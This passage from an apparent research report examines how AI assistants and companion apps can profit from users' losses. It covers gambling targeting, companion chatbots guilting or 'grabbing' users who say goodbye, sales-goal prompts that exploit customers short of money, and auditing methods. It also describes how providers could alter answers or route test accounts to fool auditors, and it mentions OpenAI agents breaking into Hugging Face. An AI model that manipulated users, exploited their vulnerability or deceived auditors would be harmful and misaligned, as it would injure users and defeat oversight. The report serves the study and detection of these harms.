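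The strongest report of automated targeting came from The New York Times in September 2026. According to a summary in the gambling trade press (Tupikova, 2026, *NYT*), DraftKings built a model in 2023 that ranked online casino players by how much they would lose per promotion. The company directed bonuses towards those with the highest scores and shelved a model of gambling harm. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026), a critical commentary, notes that former DraftKings employees spoke to the Times on the record, which makes the report harder to dismiss than one based on anonymous sources.

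Suppose a company uses such a model to decide whether to give each of two players a $20 bonus. The first would lose $100 this month without the bonus and $150 with it, so the company would come out $30 ahead after paying for the bonus. The second would lose $40 without the bonus and $45 with it, so the offer would cost the company $15, and only the first player gets it.

Many shops use the same method to decide who gets a coupon, but their customers get goods for the extra money they spend, while users of these apps lose it. The model can also identify addicted players without any information about addiction, because people who can't resist a bonus respond most and so tend to score highly. A second model that predicted harm could remove them from the list, so it matters if a company shelves one, although it might do so because the model didn't work.

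According to Tupikova (2026), *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*, DraftKings told three Democratic lawmakers that it does not target likely losers, but it withheld figures on customers' losses and its revenue from them. Without those figures, the denial is hard to assess. In an online casino, almost everyone who plays for long enough is a likely loser. On a game that keeps an average of 2% of each stake, a player who bets $50,000 in a year can expect to lose $1,000, and one who bets $5,000 can expect to lose $100. A company that sent bonuses to its biggest bettors could therefore truthfully say that it had never looked at losses, while still reaching nearly the same people as one that targeted the biggest expected losers.

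By early October, Massachusetts was investigating DraftKings' use of AI and Maine was monitoring it, though the company denies wrongdoing (ReadWrite, *DraftKings AI*, 2026). Louisiana extended the company's licence only until 19 February while state regulators review the company's AI practices and some shareholder issues (ReadWrite, *DraftKings Louisiana License Extension*, 2026). A proposed class action in Massachusetts similarly alleges that DraftKings uses AI to find vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then entices them with promotions (Law360, *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*).

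Nobody outside the company knows how much of its marketing works this way. Fintool gives a second-hand figure of 70% for the share of promotional spending that algorithms determine. Even if that figure is right, algorithms can allocate promotions for many purposes, such as winning back customers who have left for a rival. None of these complaints concerns a conversation. The reported model selects who receives an offer, while a chatbot would generate the messages to that person. The risk in combining them is that the chatbot could start a conversation with the model's estimate of how much more the customer is likely to lose if encouraged.

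### Limits on winning customers

Sports betting differs from casino games because a few skilled customers can expect to win. In October 2026, CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* reported that companies offer extravagant perks to people who lose large sums and limit how much successful bettors can stake.

Restricting skilled customers' bets limits a bookmaker's losses, as selective hedging limits a broker's, but the bookmaker refuses most of the bet instead of passing it on. If a skilled customer stakes $1,000 a week and makes an average profit of 3%, the bookmaker loses an average of $30 a week. If it limits the customer to $20 a week, it loses an average of 60 cents.

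Bookmakers have a reasonable case for limiting bettors with better information, who profit from pricing mistakes. A bookmaker that couldn't restrict them might offer everyone else worse odds. But a company that limits winners has to estimate which customers will win, so it must also have a good idea of which will lose. This doesn't prove that it sends perks to likely losers because they lose, but limits and perks together leave it with customers who lose more, on average, than the people who originally signed up.

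FanDuel and DraftKings say they provide tools to help addicted gamblers slow down, according to CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans*. This answers only part of the criticism, because compulsive bettors have to choose to use the tools, while bonuses arrive without their asking.

DraftKings is also moving into prediction markets. *The Early Line*, a newsletter, quotes the company as planning a market-making division to bring its "own liquidity" to these markets. As with Kalshi's affiliated market maker, the company would then gain from some of its customers' losses. If an app offered both a sportsbook and a prediction market, its assistant would also have to choose which to suggest for a bet, and the same bet could earn the operator very different amounts in each.

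### How far young investors trust AI

An assistant's conflict of interest matters more if people believe what it tells them. In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that four in five had used AI for help with investing. The table shows the share who trusted each source.

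| Source | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| AI tools | 56% |
| TV and radio | 47% |
| Press | 46% |
| Social media influencers | 29% |

Thirty-eight percent thought it was fine to base an investment decision only on AI output. Yet 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check its sources. If these percentages all describe the full sample, at least 29% both trust AI and know it can be wrong, and at least 24% think they should check its sources but also think it is fine to rely on AI alone. Many of these people evidently see AI as useful but fallible. That is a sensible view of a neutral adviser, but it may not protect them from a biased one, because someone looking for mistakes may not notice when accurate advice serves the operator.

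The survey also found that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the official schemes if AI advice went wrong. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the FCA's rules, but a tool that a firm sets up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within them, so anyone picturing a broker's own advice tool might have been partly right. The two kinds of assistant can look almost identical on a phone, so users may trust a general chatbot too much because they assume it is regulated, or fail to complain about a broker's assistant when they could because they have learned that chatbots are unregulated.

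The sample is large enough to show that these beliefs are common. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points on the 44% figure, but the FCA recruited respondents through an online survey platform, whose users may be more comfortable with AI than other people their age. A much larger study by the asset manager Fidelity International found lower rates of use. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports that 23% of British retail investors use generative AI to support investment decisions, with rates of 36% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5% among those over 55.

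The two surveys may both be right, because the FCA counted anyone who had ever used AI for help with investing, including people who had not yet bought an investment, while Fidelity asked investors what supports their decisions. Neither set of published results shows whether people know how an assistant's operator makes money, or whether they would trust the assistant less if they did. Both surveys also record only what people say about AI, so they can't show how many have followed its advice or lost money by doing so.

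## AI companions that earn from continued use

A bookmaker earns the money its customers lose. The operator of an AI companion sells conversation, and its users mainly risk their time, sleep and relationships, as well as the money they pay. Whether the operator resembles an unhedged broker depends on how it charges and how heavy use affects people.

### How companion apps charge

Most companion apps sell subscriptions or extra features, and some show advertisements. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular ones: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Chai, Replika, Character.AI and Flourish. The first three carried advertisements, and all six except Flourish sold premium features. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

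MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie and its domestic version, Xingye, broke down the two apps' income in a draft share prospectus.

| Source of income | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $14.6 million | $11.2 million |
| Subscriptions | $4.0 million | $6.6 million |
| Credits for virtual items | $0.9 million | $1.0 million |

Advertisers pay when a user views or clicks an ad, so ad income tends to rise with time spent in the app. Subscribers pay in advance and can't get a refund. Pandaily's *MiniMax's App Talkie Generates Significant Advertising Revenue* reports that premium subscribers get longer conversations with the characters.

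Talkie has also sold companion "cards" through a gacha system, according to KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom*. In a gacha, the user pays for a draw without knowing which card will come up. If a draw cost $1 and the user had a 5% chance of getting the card they wanted, they would spend $20 on average to get it.

Conversations are also valuable as data, because an operator can use them to train its models or choose advertisements. Heavy users probably supply more of this data. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the Character.AI users who used chatbots most intensively at the start of the study disclosed more about themselves a year later.

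Each reply costs the operator money for computing power. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's consumer apps, which include a video generator, brought in $38.0 million and cost $36.2 million to run. When a subscriber with unlimited messages chats all night, the operator's costs rise and its income does not, so it wants that subscriber to renew but chat less. An operator that relies on advertising gains from the extra hours as long as the ads earn more than the replies cost.

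MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that consumer-app income doubled to $42.6 million, partly because of higher user engagement. The company doesn't say how much of that came from Talkie.

### When more use is worse for the user

An hour with an AI companion might replace an hour of television, in which case the user has lost little, or it might replace sleep or dinner with a friend. No one records these losses the way a broker records its customers' losses, so researchers have to ask people about their loneliness and social lives, then estimate how they would have fared without the app.

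Use is most clearly unwanted when the user has already tried to stop. De Freitas and colleagues therefore studied what happens when people say goodbye. Users of three chatbots said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye, the operator can identify the exact moment it is about to lose that user's attention.

### How the apps reply to a goodbye

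De Freitas and colleagues tested the six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
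| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed for an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13%, the companion acted as if the user needed its permission to go, for example by describing itself grabbing the user's arm.

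The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. It is weaker evidence that an app's business model causes the manipulation. Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of manipulation among the other five apps, while Replika had no advertisements and more than twice Chai's rate. With only six apps, many other differences could explain the results.

The researchers don't know whether the tactics came from developers' instructions, from training or from a side effect of training. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, so some possessive replies may reflect how the user wrote the character. Others may come from operators keeping whichever version of an app holds users longest.

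### Whether the replies keep people talking

De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and said goodbye to it. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with either one of the same manipulative replies or a different neutral one, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they wanted to quit the app.

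| Companion's reply | Messages sent after the farewell | Time spent after the farewell | Wish to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

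The paper reports that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the ratio is so large because people who got a neutral reply sent almost nothing. Even the most effective tactic kept people chatting for only about 80 seconds longer. If it worked every day, it would add roughly eight hours a year, though users might learn to ignore it.

The promise of "one more thing" kept participants in the conversation by making them curious. Greater enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. All five tactics provoked some anger, which led people to write more but not to stay longer. In about three quarters of 250 conversations where the participant wrote back, they said again that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, even when the companion had just described grabbing their arm.

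These participants were paid and told to say goodbye, so they may have been more eager to leave, or less attached to the companion, than a lonely user would be. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

An operator's concern for its reputation may protect users from only some manipulative replies. Begging and grabbing made people want to quit, so an operator that cares about renewals has a reason to remove such replies. But the reply that kept people longest did not increase their wish to quit, although they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so competition would probably do little to discourage it.

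### Loneliness and dependence

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. It also describes research in which people who turned to companions because they were lonely grew more disconnected from others as they kept using them.

Longer experiments have found less benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness, social health or relationships, according to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the study, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that companions are habit-forming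 for everyone who tries them, but a trial this small could easily miss a modest effect. People assigned to a companion may also respond differently from those who seek one out.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a set of randomised trials with 3,534 participants, provides the strongest evidence of dependence. The researchers adjusted models internally to vary how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people found the relationship-seeking models less appealing, yet they showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. There was no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health. If subscribers follow the same pattern, some will keep renewing a product they enjoy less and less, and an operator that looks only at renewals will think they are satisfied.

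Users became most attached to models with moderately relationship-seeking behavior. An operator that tuned its companion for attachment might therefore end up with one that seemed pleasant rather than clingy.

In another experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who stopped using AI became less lonely and socialised more, relative to a control group. Their satisfaction with their social lives also rose, but the rise could be due to chance. The experiment covered all kinds of AI use, including for work, so it can't show how much of the change came from giving up AI companionship. Participants also knew they had stopped, which may have prompted them to make plans with friends.

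Other studies follow people over time without changing what they do. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports "a pretty clear no" on whether chatbots make people less lonely, but its headline claims that they make people lonelier. Such a study can show whether chatbot use or loneliness tends to rise first, but something else, such as a bereavement, could cause both. The researchers tracked major life events, which reduces but does not remove that problem.

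Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavy use had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for users' initial well-being. The difference was mostly linked to spending less time with other people in person, but this link was weak. For each standard deviation of heavier use, the difference in well-being linked to less time with others was only about 0.02 standard deviations.

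The study also measured users' time with others and their well-being in the same follow-up survey. Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who were already becoming unhappy may have withdrawn from friends and chatted more. Almost two thirds of the original participants did not complete the follow-up, and their experiences could have been quite different.

A 2026 Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 found that a third had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the correlation. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI for companionship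 had one too.

### The operators' case

Operators can reply that people value these products and can stop using them whenever they like. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults surveyed in May 2026 used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these users, 59% agreed that it gave them the support they needed, and half used it to talk through personal problems or feelings. For someone with nobody else to talk to at 3 a.m., a companion may be the only conversation available.

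Of the 439 Character.AI users in the follow-up survey, 108 had stopped using the app, and De Freitas and colleagues describe the whole industry as losing many of its users over time. A user can leave without paying anything more, whereas a CFD customer may have to accept a large loss to close a position.

This defence is strongest for light users. Zhang and colleagues found that the people who used the app most at the start were the least likely to have stopped a year later. They may have stayed because they liked it most, or because they found it hardest to give up. Leaving can also be painful. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reacted in ways that resembled grief. Departures do not show that a product is harmless either, since customers also leave CFD brokers, often after losing money.

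### Three companions compared with a broker

Three hypothetical companions charge their users in different ways. The first costs $10 a month. The second charges two cents a message, and its typical user sends 500 messages a month. The third costs $10 a month and offers a $20 upgrade once a month. Normally 2% of users buy the upgrade, but 10% buy it when they are distressed, so the operator times its offers for when users are distressed. The table shows the average monthly income from each user, before subtracting the cost of computing.

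| Companion | Ordinary month | Twice as many messages | Same messages, but the user is distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Fee per message | $10.00 | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| Upgrades sold in distress | $10.40 | $10.40 | $12.00 |

An operator that charges a flat monthly fee gains from harm to a user only if the harm keeps that user subscribed. Suppose the fee is $10, and one user makes friends and cancels after six months, while another stays lonely and cancels after 24. The operator earns $60 from the first and $240 from the second. This gives it a reason not to help users outgrow the product, but the studies don't show that companions prolong subscriptions by making people lonelier. The operator gains from long use, which is sometimes harmful, so the comparison with an unhedged broker is weak.

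An operator that charges per message is like a hedged broker that charges per trade. It earns the same whether a message comforts the user or keeps them awake. Advertising works in much the same way, and most of Talkie's income has come from this kind of arrangement.

The average retail CFD customer loses money, but the experiments on companions have found little or no harm on average. The heaviest users are the ones in danger. At two cents a message, someone who sends 5,000 messages a month pays $100, as much as ten typical users, so the operator would lose the most revenue if that person cut back.

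Only the third operator gains from harm itself. If a user becomes distressed but chats no more than usual, the operator's expected income rises by $1.60, which meets the strict definition of revenue from user losses. A therapist also finds more clients when more people are distressed, but sells treatment meant to end the distress. If the operator's upgrade helps, the sale may also leave the user better off. However, the operator controls a character the user may be attached to, so it could cause the distress with a cold or reproachful message and then sell the remedy.

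Even this operator gains much less from harm than an unhedged broker does. It makes $1.60 from a month of misery that the user might have paid hundreds of dollars to avoid, so a modest penalty could make the practice unprofitable if anyone detected it. There appears to be no public evidence that any companion app times its offers this way. De Freitas and colleagues tested only how apps reply to a goodbye, so they would not have found one that did.

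## How to detect the conflict in an AI assistant

An investigator who wants to show that an AI assistant serves its operator at its users' expense has to establish both that the operator earns more when users do worse and that the assistant makes them do worse. The evidence on brokers, bookmakers and companion apps suggests five methods, each of which can help establish part of this.

| Method | Access needed | What it can show |
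|---|---|---|
| Trace the money | Contracts, accounts, hedging records | Whether the operator gains from losses |
| Inspect the assistant | Prompts, training data, records of experiments | What the operator asked for or selected |
| Run paired tests | Two versions of the assistant | Whether a particular change alters the advice |
| Pose as different customers | Ordinary user accounts | Whether vulnerable people get worse advice |
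| Compare users' results | The operator's cooperation or a legal order | Whether the assistant costs users money |

### Why high losses are not enough

A broker's assistant may have no effect on losses even if its users lose money more often than other customers do. Suppose 85% of beginners and 60% of experienced traders lose money whether or not they use the assistant. If beginners make up 80% of its users but only 20% of other customers, then 80% of users and 65% of other customers will lose money.

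A high loss rate among users is a good reason to investigate, but the investigator also needs evidence of how the operator makes money and how the assistant behaves.

### Tracing the money

The investigator first has to find out who receives the money when a customer loses. This requires contracts, profit statements and hedging records from both the operator and its affiliates. A search of share registers would have missed FXCM's hidden market maker, because a trader, rather than FXCM, owned all of it. Payroll records might have exposed it. The CFTC found that FXCM paid extra bonuses to two employees who helped the market maker, and that the market maker reimbursed FXCM. One of the employees spent about 80% of each working week at the market maker's offices from 2011 to 2014.

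An operator could pay the company that supplies its assistant a share of customers' losses and call it a volume fee. To check, an investigator can compare the payments with both trading volume and losses. Suppose customers trade €100 million in March and again in April, but lose twice as much in April. A volume fee would stay the same, while a share of losses would double. The investigator should also check what determines the bonuses of the staff who manage the assistant, since a team paid on deposits has a reason to choose whichever version brings in the most deposits.

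This method would have exposed the conflict at FXCM, AGM Markets and Union Standard. It works best for an investigator with the power to demand documents, because FXCM gave false answers when its self-regulatory body asked questions. But it establishes only a motive, since a broker with an unhedged book might still run an honest assistant. It could also miss a fully hedged broker whose assistant pushes customers into pointless trades.

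### Inspecting the assistant

A system prompt with nothing improper in it does not clear the operator, because an assistant can learn habits from training that its written instructions forbid. AGM's account managers likewise gave personal advice although a contract forbade it. Besides the system prompt, an investigator needs the fine-tuning examples, the score used in training, and any customer data or extra text that the operator's software adds during a conversation.

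The records of the operator's experiments may be the most revealing evidence. They show which versions it tried, how it scored them and whether it rejected one that was better for customers. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer of predictive models can pick a self-serving version from many equally accurate ones and still pass an audit of its code and data, unless the developer registered its search plan beforehand.

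An operator's own experiments usually can't show whether its assistant is honest. Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that a test based on sales gives a version of the assistant the same score whether it found the customer a better match or talked them into a worse one. The test records would be much more useful if they included what happened to the customers afterwards.

Inspecting the prompt can also produce false alarms, because a model may ignore a bad instruction. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-6.1 Sol steered customers towards the operator's preferred option in at most 2.1% of replies, even when the prompt told it to. Such a prompt is evidence of what the operator wanted, but not that customers were harmed.

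Access to a model's internal calculations helps more in some audits than in others. Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated three kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups. Internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted the answer to a different query. It also helped detect lies by four language models, though most of the benefit came from the first layer of internal data. A lie detector would not catch bad advice that contains no false statement.

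### Running paired tests

Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination in their flight experiment, which was enough to reveal large differences. A paired test, run with and without the operator's instructions, needs many more conversations to detect small differences.

Suppose 25% of an assistant's recommendations are harmful with the operator's instructions and 20% without them. The investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference (5% significance). The number of conversations needed with each version is approximately

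(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80] / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,100.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed.

| Harmful rate without instructions | Harmful rate with instructions | Conversations with each version |
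|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |

These sample sizes are for two unrelated sets of conversations. Sending each request to both versions and comparing the paired answers can reduce the number needed. If 7% of requests get harmful advice only with the instructions and 2% only without them, about 280 matched pairs are enough to detect the same five-point difference. The requests still need to be varied, since asking one question 280 times would show only how the assistant handles that question.

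Mistakes in judging the replies further increase the number of conversations needed. Suppose the judge, usually another language model, misses 20% of harmful recommendations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. True rates of 25% and 20% would then appear as 27.5% and 24%. The investigator would need about 2,450 unmatched conversations with each version to detect this smaller gap.

Software errors can severely distort the results of these tests. Maier and colleagues first measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, where they expected about 65%, because the judging model ran out of space before giving its verdict. In another test, they found that assistants hid the sponsorship in only 3% of cases, while the original study had reported about 96%. The judging model had been reading the assistant's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, instead of only the reply to the customer.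 Investigators should therefore read a sample of the replies themselves and keep all the replies for others to check.

Testers should also keep the exact model they test. When Maier and colleagues repeated the original study, GPT-4o recommended sponsored flights less often, and they suspect that the model behind the name had changed.

Liu designed a paired test for travel companies. A simulated traveller considers the same holiday twice, once after reading a message from a model told it is selling for commission and once after reading plain facts. Across 143 pairs, the sales message raised the acceptance rate by 7.7 percentage points with one simulated traveller and 3.5 points with another, though the second result could be due to chance. Liu suggests a company could report the first figure as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions, but this would overstate the problem in ordinary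 use because the test included only holidays the traveller was close to accepting or rejecting.

Such a test would have been impossible with EuropeFX's human account managers. It would have found nothing at FXCM, because the conflict affected how the firm routed orders, not what it advised customers to buy.

### Posing as different customers

Financial regulators already use a version of the fourth method. France's markets regulator, the AMF, sent mystery shoppers to bank branches between September 2025 and February 2026, some posing as cautious investors and others as keen risk-takers. The AMF's *Mystery shopping visits to bank branches* reports that advisers' questions to prospective clients were inadequate and had become worse since the previous two campaigns.

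The AMF also had mystery shoppers test 14 mobile investment providers between November 2024 and January 2025. At most of them, the shoppers could buy an investment in fewer than ten clicks, according to *AMF Finds Mobile Investing Apps Cut the Process to Under 10 Clicks* (Chepkova, 2026). AMF's *2024 Mobile Path Mystery Shopping Visits* (2025) describes the exercise as a qualitative study of marketing practices, not as supervision.

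Jiang and colleagues made the method more precise. They wrote customer messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". They first recorded which of two options each model recommended without a sales goal, then told it to sell the other. One model always advised an airline customer to take a $420 refund when it had no sales goal. When told to promote a $150 voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

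The nine open models used a customer's circumstances against them more often when given the sales goal. The increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those without money worries, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. But customers who admitted knowing little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know it well, so an investigator can't assume which customers an assistant will treat worst.

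Measuring this kind of targeting takes many conversations, because the investigator has to compare the goal's effect on vulnerable customers with its effect on everyone else. If the goal raises the harmful rate from 20% to 25% for vulnerable customers and leaves it at 20% for everyone else, the investigator needs about 2,100 conversations in each of four groups: both kinds of customer, with and without the goal.

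Jiang and colleagues also trained software to detect exploitative sales talk in a conversation without seeing the prompt. It was right 83% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of exploitative and ordinary sales pitches. Exploitation may be rarer in practice. If only 100 of 1,000 sales pitches were exploitative, software that was 83% accurate on both kinds would correctly flag 83 pitches and wrongly flag 153.

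It was harder to show that the operator caused the exploitation. When the prompt included an instruction to hide the assistant's goal, the software could barely detect whether a sales pitch came from an operator's instruction. It scored 53% on models it had not seen in training, against 50% for guessing. Including examples of hidden goals in its training raised this to 84%, but an operator could invent new ways to hide a goal. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up.

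Recorded mystery-shopping calls would probably have caught the account managers at AGM and EuropeFX, who routinely gave personal advice. Testers can also examine companion apps without the operators' help, as *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) did with invented users in crisis. A trading assistant is harder to test because it may respond more to a customer's account history than to their messages. A realistic test would need an account with real losses, like the one the ProPublica reporter built up at DraftKings.

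### Comparing users' results

The most direct way to measure harm is to give randomly chosen customers a neutral assistant while the rest keep the operator's usual one. The neutral version should have the same market information and features, but no training or instructions designed to raise revenue. Random assignment puts similar proportions of beginners and experienced traders in both groups. After several months, the investigator compares the two groups on customers' results after charges and on the operator's income.

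If the usual assistant raises the operator's income without making customers worse off, it may be a better product. If income rises and customers' results fall, the operator is profiting from an assistant that hurts its customers.

Trading results vary so much that the groups have to be large. If the standard deviation of customers' results is €4,000, detecting an average difference of €120 takes about 17,400 customers in each group. A small broker doesn't have that many, so it would have to compare something less variable, such as the leverage customers choose. This is weaker evidence because lower leverage does not always mean a better result.

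It would be wrong for an investigator to assign people to an assistant they already believe is harmful, but an operator that has released its assistant to everyone can withdraw it from some users. Britain's FCA runs a programme in which financial firms test AI under real conditions. The second group of firms began testing in April 2026 and will finish by the end of the year, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027 (FCA, 2026). A programme like this could include a randomised comparison of customers' results.

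Justice Wigney had to estimate the harm at EuropeFX, which a comparison group could have measured. A comparison group would probably not have revealed any harm at FXCM, because any cost to customers was tiny compared with the normal variation in their results.

### An assistant that passes one audit and fails another

Cedar, an invented broker, hedges none of its customers' trades. In the system prompt, Cedar instructs its assistant to explain products accurately, repeat the official risk warning and never promise a profit. An investigator who reads the prompt finds nothing wrong.

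Cedar chose this assistant from twelve versions because it brought in the most revenue per customer. When someone asks how large a position to open, the assistant tends to use one near the maximum as its example. Nobody at Cedar asked for this. A regulator then gives the assistant to 20,000 customers and a neutral one to 20,000 others, and compares the results after three months.

| Average per customer | Cedar's assistant | Neutral assistant |
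|---|---|---|
| Number of trades | 30 | 30 |
| Size of each position | €12,400 | €10,000 |
| Charges paid | €248 | €200 |
| Result after charges | −€620 | −€500 |
| Cedar's income | €620 | €500 |

With a standard deviation of €4,000, a gap of €120 between groups this large would arise by chance less than once in 300 trials. Cedar's assistant therefore passes the prompt inspection but fails the comparison of results. The prompt accurately shows Cedar's instructions, but the assistant's harmful habit came from how Cedar chose between versions.

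A paired test could also miss the problem. If the investigator removes the system prompt and repeats the requests, the habit remains, so the two sets of answers look alike. The investigator would have to compare the assistant with one of the versions that Cedar rejected.

Even the comparison of results cannot show whether Cedar kept its customers' losses, which only its hedging records would show. If Cedar had hedged every trade, its income would have been €248 from the first group and €200 from the second. Revenue would still have risen as customers' results fell, but because of higher charges.

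### How an operator could pass an audit

An operator that recognises an investigator can show them a better assistant than its customers get. Test accounts may be easy to spot if they are new, hold little money and send hundreds of similar questions. The operator could direct those accounts to a harmless version of the assistant, or delay releasing a more profitable version until the audit is over.

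A provider may have to change very few answers to deceive an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers an audit of whether a model treats two groups equally. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, the provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by altering two answers. The paper proposes including some check queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from asking the public version of the model. If the provider alters only two of the 400 answers, 50 check queries have about a 22% chance of catching it, even if the auditor notices every altered answer among them. If it alters 40, they are almost certain to catch it.

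*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) explains that sending all the questions at once makes it easier for the provider to cheat, because it can see the whole test before it answers. An investigator can instead spread the questions over several weeks and many ordinary accounts and compare the answers with what real customers received.

A single answer from an assistant's developer interface (API) is also poor evidence of what shoppers see on its public website. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through both routes. When the same question was asked moments apart, an average of only 12% of the cited websites appeared in both answers for ChatGPT, and 15% for Gemini. Answers also varied when questions were repeated on the public sites. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the service,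 some attempts called a product "best" and others did not.

Investigators often have to accept whatever access the company offers. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues note that they could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An investigation of a broker's assistant on those terms could easily miss a habit like the one at Cedar.

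### Access to conversations and its privacy cost

Logs of real conversations are harder to stage than answers to test questions, and they show how the assistant treats kinds of customers that testers didn't think to imitate. They also contain details of people's debts, illnesses and family problems. Even with names removed, a customer who mentioned their job, their town and a recent divorce may still be identifiable.

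American courts have ordered disclosure on a large scale. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. The case concerned copyright, not harmful advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that the magistrate judge had found that OpenAI failed to show a risk to users' privacy, given that those details were removed and a court order restricted how the other side could use the logs.

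Researchers can instead ask users to donate their conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) used logs from a survey of 303 people who talked to Replika or Character.AI. 167 people agreed to share their conversations, but 37 of them sent only screenshots, which left usable transcripts from 130. The researchers analysed the transcripts on their own computers and reworded the quotations they published. Donation lets users choose what to share, but those with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to share them. The transcripts also leave out the settings that shaped the replies, a limitation that *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) acknowledges in its study of donated conversations.

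In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to request data from the largest online services. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the act in August 2026, and the added obligations apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and publish a database of its advertisements. They think it is unsettled whether the rules cover ordinary chats that don't search the web, which may include many requests for personal advice.

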